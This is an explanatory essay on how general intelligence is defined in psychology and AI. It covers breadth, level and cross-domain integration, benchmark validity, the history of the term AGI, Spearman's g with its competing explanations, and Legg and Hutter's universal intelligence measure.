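# General intelligence: how it is defined, and how the combining of fields is tested in machines

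## What is being defined: breadth, level and the combining of fields

General intelligence is, broadly, the ability to do well at many kinds of mental task rather than just one. Psychologists apply the term to people, and computer scientists apply it to machines. Computer scientists call an AI system that has general intelligence, usually at or above the human level, an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Researchers don't agree on a more precise definition. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence from science and engineering, in a paper that Ben Goertzel mentions in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*.

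General intelligence is hard to define partly because the phrase covers three properties that can vary separately: how many things a mind can do, how well it does them, and whether it can use those abilities together.

### Breadth, level and integration

Breadth is how many different kinds of task a person or system can handle, and level is how well they perform a given kind. A pocket calculator has almost no breadth but a very high level, since it divides long numbers faster and more reliably than anyone alive. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* contrasts the calculator with the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text. These models were barely articulate, but a user could ask them for almost anything.

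Early chatbots built on such models were also uneven across tasks. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) graded ChatGPT and its rivals as of September 2023. They rated the chatbots "Competent" at short essays and simple code, meaning at least as good as the median skilled adult. They rated them "Emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, meaning about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better.

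Breadth and level are different things, but nobody can count breadth without first fixing a level. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches some target threshold. In symbols, if *s*ᵢ is a system's score on the *i*-th kind of task and *t* is the threshold, then

breadth at *t* = the number of kinds *i* for which *s*ᵢ ≥ *t*.

Suppose two systems are tested on ten kinds of task, each marked out of 100. The first scores 50 on all ten. The second scores 100 on five and 0 on the other five, an extreme case of what researchers call a jagged profile. Both average 50. With a threshold of 40, the first system passes on ten kinds of task and the second on five, so the first is twice as broad. With a threshold of 60, the first has no breadth, while the second still passes on five. Anyone who calls a system "general" should therefore state the threshold,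 because an average doesn't show how many kinds of task meet it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the same point about a far more abstract score, on which two agents with very different abilities can get the same result.

Breadth also comes in degrees. Morris and colleagues sort systems only into "narrow" and "general". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this split and proposed five grades of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. Goertzel doubts that any real system could reach the top of such a scale, since each will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

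The third property, the combining of fields, is easy to miss because a system can lack it and still pass an exam in every field. An example is a panel of experts who sit in separate rooms and never talk to each other, with a clerk who carries each question to the right room. The panel has breadth, and it has an expert's level in each field. A dealer brings in a letter dated 1780. The chemist finds a certain dye in the ink and correctly reports that the dye existed in 1780. The historian sees nothing wrong with the contents. The historian knows that a blockade kept that dye out of the writer's town until 1790, but doesn't know that the ink contains it. Together, the two facts show that the letter is a forgery, but neither expert has both, and more knowledge of chemistry would not help the chemist.

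The panel lacks cross-domain integration, which means using knowledge or methods from two or more fields together to do what no single field allows. It differs from transfer, in which learning in one field improves performance in another. A physicist who learns economics quickly because the mathematics is familiar shows transfer, and she integrates the two fields when she uses both to solve one problem.

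In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) come close to this idea. They divide the mind into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks such as perception, memory and reasoning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites, which they added because a tester also needs to know how well a system can use several faculties at once. But using several faculties together does not require combining fields. A hard chemistry problem may need memory, attention and reasoning but no knowledge from outside chemistry, and the chemist in the closed room can solve it.

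### Definitions, operational definitions and tests

A definition gives the meaning of a word. An operational definition replaces that meaning with a procedure and a pass mark, so that two people who apply it to the same system should get the same answer. A test is one run of the procedure, with particular questions and judges.

The oldest operational definition of intelligence in the field is Alan Turing's. According to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, Turing found intelligence too hard to define and in 1950 proposed a test instead. A machine counts as intelligent if it can hold a general conversation in text and a judge who reads the exchange cannot reliably tell the machine from the person. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed this test in a live competition in 2014.

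Most definitions of AGI don't include a procedure for testing it. Legg, for instance, counts an artificial agent as an AGI if it can do the kinds of mental tasks that people can usually do. Kahn asks which tasks and which people. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) also asks under what conditions of access and effort. A system said to beat "the average human" may have been compared with a tired volunteer who had no reference books or with a professional who had a week to spare.

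The Turing test specifies a procedure, but that does not make it a good test of intelligence. Eugene Goostman won a Turing test competition but had few other human abilities. Eliza, a mid-1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist with stock replies such as "Tell me more", had already persuaded some users that it understood them. Morris and colleagues conclude that in practice the test often shows how easy people are to fool. Psychologists would say that it lacks construct validity, meaning that it does not measure the ability it is said to measure.

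The same question applies to every AI benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, use the example of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems scored by whether the final answer matches exactly. The score is meant to represent "multi-step mathematical reasoning", but it takes evidence to show that it does. They reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles introducing them gave any evidence of construct validity. Nearly half of the definitions they found were of contested concepts.

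One way to gather such evidence is to see which benchmarks rank models similarly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. BBQ is a benchmark of social bias, but its accuracy rankings were closer to those of the reasoning benchmarks than to those of the other bias benchmarks. A good BBQ accuracy score may therefore reflect reasoning ability rather than fairness, yet it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. Desai and colleagues also found that tests of supposedly different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as tests of the same capability. The rankings alone cannot show whether the tests are too imprecise to separate these abilities or the abilities rise and fall together in these models.

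Norm-referenced scores, such as IQ, give a person's place in a population rather than an absolute amount of ability. Burnell and colleagues propose scoring AI systems this way, by the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms. The result depends on who is in the sample. Theirs would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English prose only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English, and the same essay may well rank lower against that stronger group. Norm-referenced scores also don't show the size of a lead, so a system that narrowly beats everyone in the sample gets the same score as one that beats them all by a wide margin.

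A model is always tested through a harness, the software that controls its input, memory and tools. If a model answers questions about historical events without a search engine, its score reflects its memory. If the harness includes a search engine, the score may reflect only how well the model searches. Burnell and colleagues admit that crediting the model with the gain is like deciding that a person has become more intelligent on being handed a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its parts and people will use the whole system anyway. They also want the human volunteers to have the same tools. Testing the whole system seems the right choice for predicting what a product will do, but the score then measures the model and harness together, and a jump in the score may come from either.

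### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the new term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997. His little-noticed paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, was about arms races and presented the technology, along with molecular manufacturing, as a threat to the military balance. Morris and colleagues reproduce his definition, which covers systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind.

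The term was introduced again, more successfully, a few years later. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities, under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative. He asked friends for alternatives, and Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". None of them knew of Gubrud. Goertzel dates the suggestion to about 2002, while Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date it to 2001. Goertzel did not love the phrase, but he preferred it to "strong AI", which the philosopher John Searle had already used for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. He also liked that it echoed the "g factor", the general factor that psychologists associate with IQ tests.

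In the book, AGI meant systems with some understanding and control of themselves that could solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve new ones. The programs of the day, by contrast, each did one thing. This definition emphasized breadth and learning more than level of ability, and Musser reports that Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

Companies changed the meaning of AGI. DeepMind put the term on the front page of its first business plan in 2010. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which shifted the measure from cognition to economic performance. According to a press report that Kahn recounts, a 2023 contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. The definition mattered because Microsoft's original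 agreement covered OpenAI's models only up to AGI.

The term "AGI" has also come to imply a level of ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who now use the term mean superintelligence, an intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive fields. He and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI because of their breadth. Morris and colleagues answered that breadth has to come with performance, and that a model that writes code but can't be relied on to get it right is not yet AGI. This debate was about breadth and level, and none of the definitions in this history mentions combining fields.

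In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Within a week, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also declared that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Brockman left readers to decide whether the model qualified, so the answer depends on each reader's definition of AGI.

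A few months before, Aguilera Briones had tested how much the answer depends on the definition, using an earlier generation of systems. The claim tested was that these systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held under definitions based on task performance but failed under those based on a profile of mental abilities, efficiency in learning, or a place in a graded scheme such as that of Morris and colleagues. Under economic definitions the claim could not be settled, for lack of evidence about replaced labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so this is more an illustration than a measurement, but the systems were the same each time and only the definition changed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise traces much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differences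 over what it is.

Five definitions recur in the dispute.

1. General intelligence is what mental tests have in common. This is the psychologists' answer, and AI researchers have debated the term largely without it, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks with some surprise.
2. It is success across many environments, which Legg and Hutter made precise as expected performance over all computable tasks.
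3. It is efficient learning. François Chollet, who designs puzzle tests for AI, holds that enough training data can buy skill at almost anything, and that intelligence lies in how efficiently a system picks up new skills.
4. It is matching the full range of human abilities, or in the version of Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.
5. It is the ability to do most paid work better than people do, as in OpenAI's charter.

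## General intelligence as what mental tests have in common

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than most people to be good at picturing how a shape would look after a half turn. Psychologists call this pattern, in which scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, the positive manifold. Gignac and Szodorai (2024) report in *Defining intelligence* that the average correlation across a wide range of tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other and 1 means that it predicts the other exactly.

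Psychologists in this tradition define general intelligence as what mental tests have in common. They measure it with the general factor, or *g*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the positive manifold, the tendency of scores on different tests to correlate positively.

### Spearman's schoolboys

The English psychologist Charles Spearman found the pattern in a small preparatory school. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he took boys who were having music lessons and compared their examination results in four subjects with their ability to tell apart two nearly identical tones and their musical talent, as ranked by the school. The correlations were as follows.

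| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive. With one small exception, the correlations also shrink towards the right and the bottom of the table, so Classics correlates most strongly with the other measures, and music and pitch most weakly. Spearman explained this by proposing that all these activities draw on one common function in different amounts, and that each also needs something specific to it. After correcting for measurement error, he estimated the correlation with the common function at 0.99 for Classics, 0.86 for mathematics and 0.70 for music. It was 0.44 for telling two weights apart, which he tested on other children.

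Spearman based this broad conclusion on only 22 boys, and he admitted that the law needed a "much vaster corroborative basis". Data from students at Columbia University fitted it only partly, which he attributed to specialisation, since students put their effort into the subjects they have chosen. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, count hundreds of later studies that found the positive manifold and call it perhaps the most replicated result in psychology.

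### The one-factor model

Spearman's idea takes one line of algebra. Put every test on the same scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 (the standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the average). A person's score on test *i* is then

*x*ᵢ = λᵢ*g* + *e*ᵢ

Here *g* is the person's standing on the general factor, on the same kind of scale. The number λᵢ is the test's loading, or its correlation with *g*. The term *e*ᵢ covers everything else that affects the score, including luck. The model assumes that the *e*ᵢ terms are uncorrelated with *g* and with each other.

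To get the correlation between two tests, multiply each person's two scores together and average over everyone. Three of the four resulting terms contain a leftover and average out to zero. The fourth is λᵢλⱼ times the average of *g*², which is 1. So the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

*r*ᵢⱼ = λᵢ × λⱼ

Suppose tests A, B, C and D have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. A then correlates 0.56 with B, 0.48 with C and 0.40 with D. B correlates 0.42 with C and 0.35 with D, and C correlates 0.30 with D.

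A researcher starts at the other end, with the correlations and no loadings. To find A's loading, she multiplies A's correlations with B and C and divides by the correlation between B and C. The loadings of B and C cancel, which leaves the square of A's:

λ_A = √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = √0.64 = 0.8

If she uses B and D instead, she gets √(0.56 × 0.40 / 0.35), which is again 0.8. Comparing these answers tests the model, because they would generally differ if more than one factor were at work. Spearman's uncorrected figures agree fairly closely, giving Classics a loading of 0.98 when calculated with French and English, and 0.92 with English and mathematics.

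Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance (the spread of its scores) that *g* accounts for. The four squared loadings here average 0.435, so *g* accounts for 43.5% of the variance in this made-up battery. In real batteries, estimates for people usually fall between 40 and 50%, so at least half of the variance in test scores typically comes from something else.

### Thurstone's objection and Carroll's hierarchy

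The assumption that mental tests have nothing in common beyond *g* turned out to be wrong. Vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more strongly with each other than either does with mental rotation, and *g* alone can't explain the difference. Spearman himself had compared two Latin exercises with two French ones and found that about a quarter of what each pair had in common was peculiar to that language.

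In 1938 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed explaining test scores without *g*, using several independent "primary mental abilities" instead. One complaint against *g*, then and since, is that a single number leaves out the information in a person's profile of abilities. But Thurstone's abilities turned out to correlate with each other, so he revised his model to include a general factor that accounted for the correlations.

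John Carroll's 1993 survey of earlier factor studies put both kinds of factor into one hierarchy. Later psychologists merged it with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn to make Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Narrow abilities, such as induction or memory span, are at the base. Those that correlate closely form broad abilities. A review that Gignac and Szodorai follow lists 17 broad abilities, including visual processing, which psychologists may test with mental rotation, and short-term memory, which they may test by asking people to repeat a string of digits. The broad abilities correlate at about 0.60 to 0.65, and *g* is above them in the hierarchy.

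The best-known broad abilities are Cattell's fluid and crystallised ability. Fluid ability is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on acquired knowledge. A common test of it is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which a person works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and picks the missing one. Crystallised ability is the use of acquired knowledge and skills, as in a vocabulary test. Fluid ability peaks in early adulthood, while crystallised ability keeps improving. From one generation to the next, scores on fluid tests have risen by as much as 15 IQ points, but scores for vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only 2 or 3 points in half a century.

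Fluid ability is the broad ability closest to *g*. Kovacs and Conway report correlations between the two of 0.93 or more, and in some studies the two were statistically identical. But CHC theorists disagree about whether *g* belongs at the top of the hierarchy. Horn preferred to leave *g* out and let the broad abilities correlate. His model usually fits the data too, since the hierarchical model is a more restricted version of it.

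### What an IQ score means

An IQ score sums up a person's results on a battery of such tests. The tester compares the raw total with those of a large sample of people of about the same age, and sets the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − sample average) / sample standard deviation

If the sample averages 40 points with a standard deviation of 8, a raw score of 52 is one and a half standard deviations above average. That is an IQ of 122.5, higher than about 93% of people if scores follow the usual bell curve. An IQ of 85 is one standard deviation below average, higher than about 16%. The scale has no true zero, so a person with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70. If everybody improved equally, a new sample would still average 100.

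Psychologists take *g* seriously partly because it predicts outcomes outside testing, including job performance, educational attainment and health (*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). The same paper cites evidence that general factors from independently built test batteries correlate above 0.95, so *g* doesn't seem to depend much on which tests a researcher chooses. Its predictive power is limited, though. Gignac and Szodorai put the variance that intelligence shares with school achievement at under 50%, which means a correlation below about 0.7. IEEE's *Human Intelligence* notes that scores also reflect the culture a test was written for and the test-taker's nutrition and schooling.

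### Gardner's separate intelligences

The American psychologist Howard Gardner argued in 1983 that people have several distinct intelligences, including musical and logical-mathematical intelligence, and that a single score does not show them. The idea is appealing because most people can think of a gifted musician who did badly at school.

Spearman also reported a boy who was the best musician in the group but "far from standing high intellectually". A correlation describes a tendency, so it allows for such exceptions. In Spearman's table, musical talent correlates between 0.51 and 0.63 with the school subjects, more strongly than it correlates with telling tones apart. If the intelligences were fully independent, these correlations would be near zero.

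The evidence supports a weaker version of Gardner's claim. Spearman's corrected loading of 0.70 for music means that *g* accounted for about half of the variance in musical talent (0.70² = 0.49), and the other half was specific to music. As Spearman discovered, *g* also explains less of the variance among people of high ability than among people of low ability. A single score therefore describes able people less well, because their strengths differ more from one field to another.

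### Four explanations of the positive manifold

Factor analysis, which summarizes the correlations between test scores using a smaller number of dimensions, can extract a general factor, *g*, whenever all the correlations are positive. Kovacs and Conway stress that this is a mathematical necessity. Finding *g* is therefore evidence only that the scores correlate positively, a pattern called the positive manifold, and psychologists still have to explain that pattern.

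Spearman guessed that *g* was a real capacity, which he called mental energy. Arthur Jensen, for decades a leading defender of *g*, favoured the speed or efficiency of the brain as the explanation. If some property of the nervous system affects every ability, people who have more of it will tend to do better on every test, and the scores will correlate. The best evidence for speed comes from very simple tasks. In one, two lines flash on a screen and the viewer says which is longer. A typical adult needs to see them for about 45 milliseconds to be reliably right. The task takes almost no knowledge, yet the time a person needs correlates at about −0.50 with scores on more complex tests. Kovacs and Conway argue, however, that attention seems to account for much of the link between speed and IQ. Another candidate is the condition of the brain's white matter, the fibres that connect its regions,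 but it explains only about 10% of the variance in *g*, and nobody has yet found a single property that explains most of it.

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice throws to imitate test scores in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916), and argued that Spearman's results fitted the absence of a general ability as well as its presence. He proposed that each test draws on a sample of many small, independent mental processes, and that two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

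The earlier example shows how well this works. Suppose the mind has 100 independent processes that all vary equally between people, and a test score is the sum of the ones the test uses. Test A uses 64 of them and test B uses 49, both picked at random. On average they will share 64% of B's 49, or 31.36. The correlation between the two sums is the number of shared processes divided by the square root of the product of the two sample sizes:

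31.36 / √(64 × 49) = 31.36 / 56 = 0.56

That is the same correlation the one-factor model gave. If C uses 36 processes and D uses 25, the other five correlations match as well, since each test's "loading" is the square root of the share of processes it uses. The data fit one factor perfectly, even though the mind that produced them has no general capacity. *Measuring mental capacity*, which develops a modern version of Thomson's model, concludes that this model and Spearman's are statistically indistinguishable, although they offer "radically different interpretations" of how the brain works.

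To choose between them, psychologists have to look beyond the correlations. Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised several objections to Thomson's account. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards should use nearly the same processes, but the two tests correlate only modestly. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, though they should sample few processes. And brain damage sometimes harms only one ability, though it should harm more if abilities relied on heavily overlapping processes.

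In 2006 van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, suggested that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help each other grow. A child with a better short-term memory finds it easier to develop good strategies for thinking, and good strategies make better use of memory. They borrowed their equations from ecology, where biologists use them for species that live together:

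d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the level of ability *i*, *a*ᵢ is the speed of its growth and *K*ᵢ is the limit it would reach alone. *M*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the help it gets from ability *j*, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

So each ability ends at its own limit plus a boost from the others. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. When they drew the limits independently and allowed no help, the correlations between abilities were near zero. When they set every *M*ᵢⱼ to 0.05, the correlations rose to about 0.5 and a one-factor model fitted the results. This happens because each ability's final level is then proportional to its own limit plus one fifth of the sum of all 16 limits. That sum is the same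 for all of a person's abilities, so it raises or lowers them together, giving an expected correlation of 0.51. In another run they removed the help and made the limits correlated, as a real general capacity would. The correlations between abilities were again about 0.5.

Their model also explains why scores in the first three years of life hardly predict scores at 18, which theories of *g* do little to explain. In the model, abilities become linked only as they develop. But if abilities help one another grow, training in one field should improve others, and experiments find very little of this transfer. Gignac and Szodorai describe two students who practised repeating digits for about 250 hours and reached 68 and 82 digits, when most adults manage about seven. In a separate experiment, training in digits did not improve memory for letters. This is a problem for the theory, though a few months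 of drill in adults may be a poor guide to what happens over a whole childhood.

Kovacs and Conway returned to Thomson's idea of overlap, but replaced his random samples with specific processes. In their process overlap theory, almost every test requires executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, while verbal or spatial processes matter only for verbal or spatial tests. Tests therefore correlate across fields, and more strongly within a field.

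In their model, a strength can make up for a weakness of the same kind but not of a different kind. The chance of a right answer is the product of the chances of coping with each kind of demand. If a person has a 0.5 chance of coping with the executive demands of a verbal problem and a 0.9 chance of coping with the words, the chance of success is 0.45. Perfect verbal ability would raise it only to 0.5. The same limit applies to a spatial problem with the same executive demands. Among people who often fail on those demands, scores of every kind therefore rise and fall together. Among people who nearly always cope with them, the specific abilities determine the result and the correlations are weaker, as Spearman found among more able people.

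John Duncan's experiments show such a failure directly. People watched two streams of letters and digits and read out the letters from one of them. A sign then told them whether to switch to the other. Almost everyone with a fluid IQ below 85 neglected the sign, and almost nobody above 100 did. Those who neglected it could still repeat the instruction afterwards, so they had understood it but failed to act on it. This supports the claim that executive processes limit performance, but not the further claim that these processes explain most of the positive manifold. Kovacs and Conway's model also allows for other causes, including mutual help.

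### Differences between people and processes inside one person

Spearman's table doesn't show which mental processes a boy used during an examination. Kovacs and Conway illustrate this with an imaginary test-taker, John. If John beats most people at vocabulary, the correlations support the prediction that he will probably beat most people at mental rotation too. But they don't show that he used general intelligence on both tests, because he may have used different abilities that tend to go together across the population. Kovacs and Conway add that the last survivor of a meteor strike would still be able to think but would have no *g*, because *g* depends on differences between people.

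A process can be essential to a test yet contribute nothing to its general factor. Some matrix puzzles use coloured shapes, and nobody can solve them reliably without telling the colours apart. But if everyone in the sample sees colour equally well, colour vision explains none of the differences in their scores. It can explain some of them only when the sample includes people with impaired colour vision.

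Jensen agreed that *g* is not a mental process. He wrote that a process "could be discovered by observing one person", while a factor appears only when a researcher compares several people. He thought of *g* as the effect of some property, such as speed, that differs between people and influences all their abilities. This explanation gives *g* a cause without requiring a separate faculty of general intelligence that people use for each problem.

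Evidence from brain damage counts against a single general ability. Some injuries impair spatial ability and spare verbal ability, and others do the reverse, which would be strange if both relied on one general ability. Defenders of *g* can reply that the injury struck a specific ability lower in the hierarchy. Some evidence does point to a common influence within individuals. In a study that Gignac and Szodorai describe, 101 people took nine tests on 100 occasions over six months. When a person's working memory was better than usual, their memory for events tended to be better too. These links were weaker than the ones between people, and something ordinary, such as a good night's sleep, might explain them.

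### A definition for people and machines

Gignac and Szodorai wanted psychologists and computer scientists to use the same words for the same things. They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" using perception and thought. Their definition of machine intelligence is the same, except that computational algorithms replace perception and thought. In the operational versions of both definitions, they replace the goal with a new standardised task whose answers can be marked objectively.

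"Maximal" separates what people can do from what they usually do. Intelligence correlates only about 0.45 with how much people typically engage in intellectual activity. The word "novel" distinguishes intelligence from achievement, which comes from instruction and practice. The students who learned to repeat 80 digits had acquired an expert skill, and their new scores no longer measured their memory as a first attempt would. Gignac and Szodorai apply the same reasoning to AI. They think high scores are better evidence of achievement than of intelligence, because developers often train systems on material that also appears in the tests.

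It is hard to say how novel a task has to be. A tester can ask a person whether they have seen a puzzle before, but may be unable to check everything in a language model's training data. Even for people, the novelty requirement is not strict. Gignac and Szodorai use a vocabulary question as an example of objective marking. The question may be new to the person, but they must have already learned the word.

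They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) separately, by analogy with *g*, as the variance that AI systems' scores share across many kinds of task. This definition doesn't require any particular level of ability. Researchers have found general factors in dogs, deer and orangutans, so weak AI systems could show one too. Ilić and Gignac (2024) looked for one across 591 models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. Under this definition, nobody can find AGI by examining one system alone, because calculating correlations requires scores from several systems. Developers who announce that their new model is an AGI mean something else by the term.

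## General intelligence as success across many environments

Finding a general factor requires comparing several people or systems. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a score for a single agent on its own. An agent is anything that perceives and acts, so the score had to suit a fly or a chess program as well as a person. They thought an IQ scale was unsuitable because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the population of machines keeps changing.

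Legg and Hutter began with ten definitions by psychologists and looked for common features. Most of the definitions describe someone who pursues goals in an outside world and has to adapt because that world is partly unfamiliar. Legg and Hutter condensed this into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...", which they then turned into a formula.

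### Agents, environments and rewards

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns it. This resembles animal training. A trainer can't explain a trick to a rat, so she feeds it when it does the right thing, and the same method works on a machine that knows no language.

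In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and earns a dollar for a right guess. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is to guess one every time. If the coins are heavily biased towards heads, a player who keeps count will notice and switch to two. The guesses are the actions, and the coins and the payout are the environment. Legg and Hutter think nearly any game, puzzle or test can be described this way.

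This definition does not consider how the agent works internally. A huge table of stored answers would count as highly intelligent if it did well in enough environments, and Legg and Hutter accept this. They want to measure how well a machine performs, and they leave the question of whether it understands anything to others.

### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set *E*

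*V*(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so *V* lies between 0 and 1. Without this limit, the ranking of two agents can depend on when they are compared. One agent may earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds and then earns 1.0 in every round. The second is behind after 100 rounds and ahead after 1,000. With the limit, how much early success counts depends on how each environment spreads its reward over time.

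*E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, including ones that involve chance. Nobody could run a test in an environment outside this set, and most environments outside it would have too little structure for an agent to learn.

*K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a particular computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A string of a trillion random digits almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will print it.

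The term 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the weight of each environment, and it halves with every extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter couldn't weight all environments equally because *E* is infinite. They favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests already rely on this principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, but then gives 58. The tester marks 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

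*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A preference for simplicity is an assumption about which worlds an agent is likely to face. A small example with only two environments, a coin game and a maze, shows how much this assumption matters.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
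|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Agent A scores 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/32 = 0.228. Agent B scores 0.5 × 1/4 + 1.0 × 1/32 = 0.156. B has the higher unweighted average, 0.75 against 0.5, but A scores higher overall because it does better in the simpler environment, which has the larger weight.

Legg and Hutter ranked some real and imaginary agents by the same reasoning. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, also scores low because it can only play chess, which is just one fairly complex environment. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a strong player, but programmers would have to reprogram Deep Blue. A crude learner that records which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher than Deep Blue because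 it gains at least a little reward in almost every environment. It scores higher still if it remembers the last two rounds, and even higher if it plans two rounds ahead. Planning helps, for example, in a playground where resting at the bottom of a slide gives a small reward, while climbing gives none until the ride down, which gives a much larger one.

Legg and Hutter were unsure where humans would rank on their measure of universal intelligence. Much of the human brain is specialized for processing input from the human senses, so they wondered whether some learning algorithms might score higher than a person.

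The formula rewards breadth but gives no separate credit for combining fields. An environment that requires both chemistry and history, as the forged letter did, is only one term in the sum. Its weight is tiny because it takes a long program to describe, so an agent that could never combine two fields would probably score only slightly lower.

### Dependence on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. A machine with a built-in command for drawing mazes needs only a short program for a maze. Suppose the maze takes 2 bits and the coin game takes 5 on another reference machine. Agent A now scores 0.9 × 1/32 + 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.053, and agent B scores 0.5 × 1/32 + 1.0 × 1/4 = 0.266. By this measure, B is now five times as intelligent as A, though both agents behave as before.

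Such changes are limited, because any reference machine can simulate any other with a translating program. Switching machines can therefore lengthen the shortest description of an environment by no more than the length of the translator. But a 3-bit shift changed the weights eightfold here, which was enough to reverse the ranking. A 100-bit translator, still a very short program, allows the weights to change by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter expected simple reference machines to give mostly similar results for highly intelligent agents, but they had no proof.

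Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that no such guarantee holds in general. They studied AIXI, Hutter's earlier theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each one by its complexity, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI therefore gets the highest possible universal intelligence score, as long as it and the scorer use the same reference machine.

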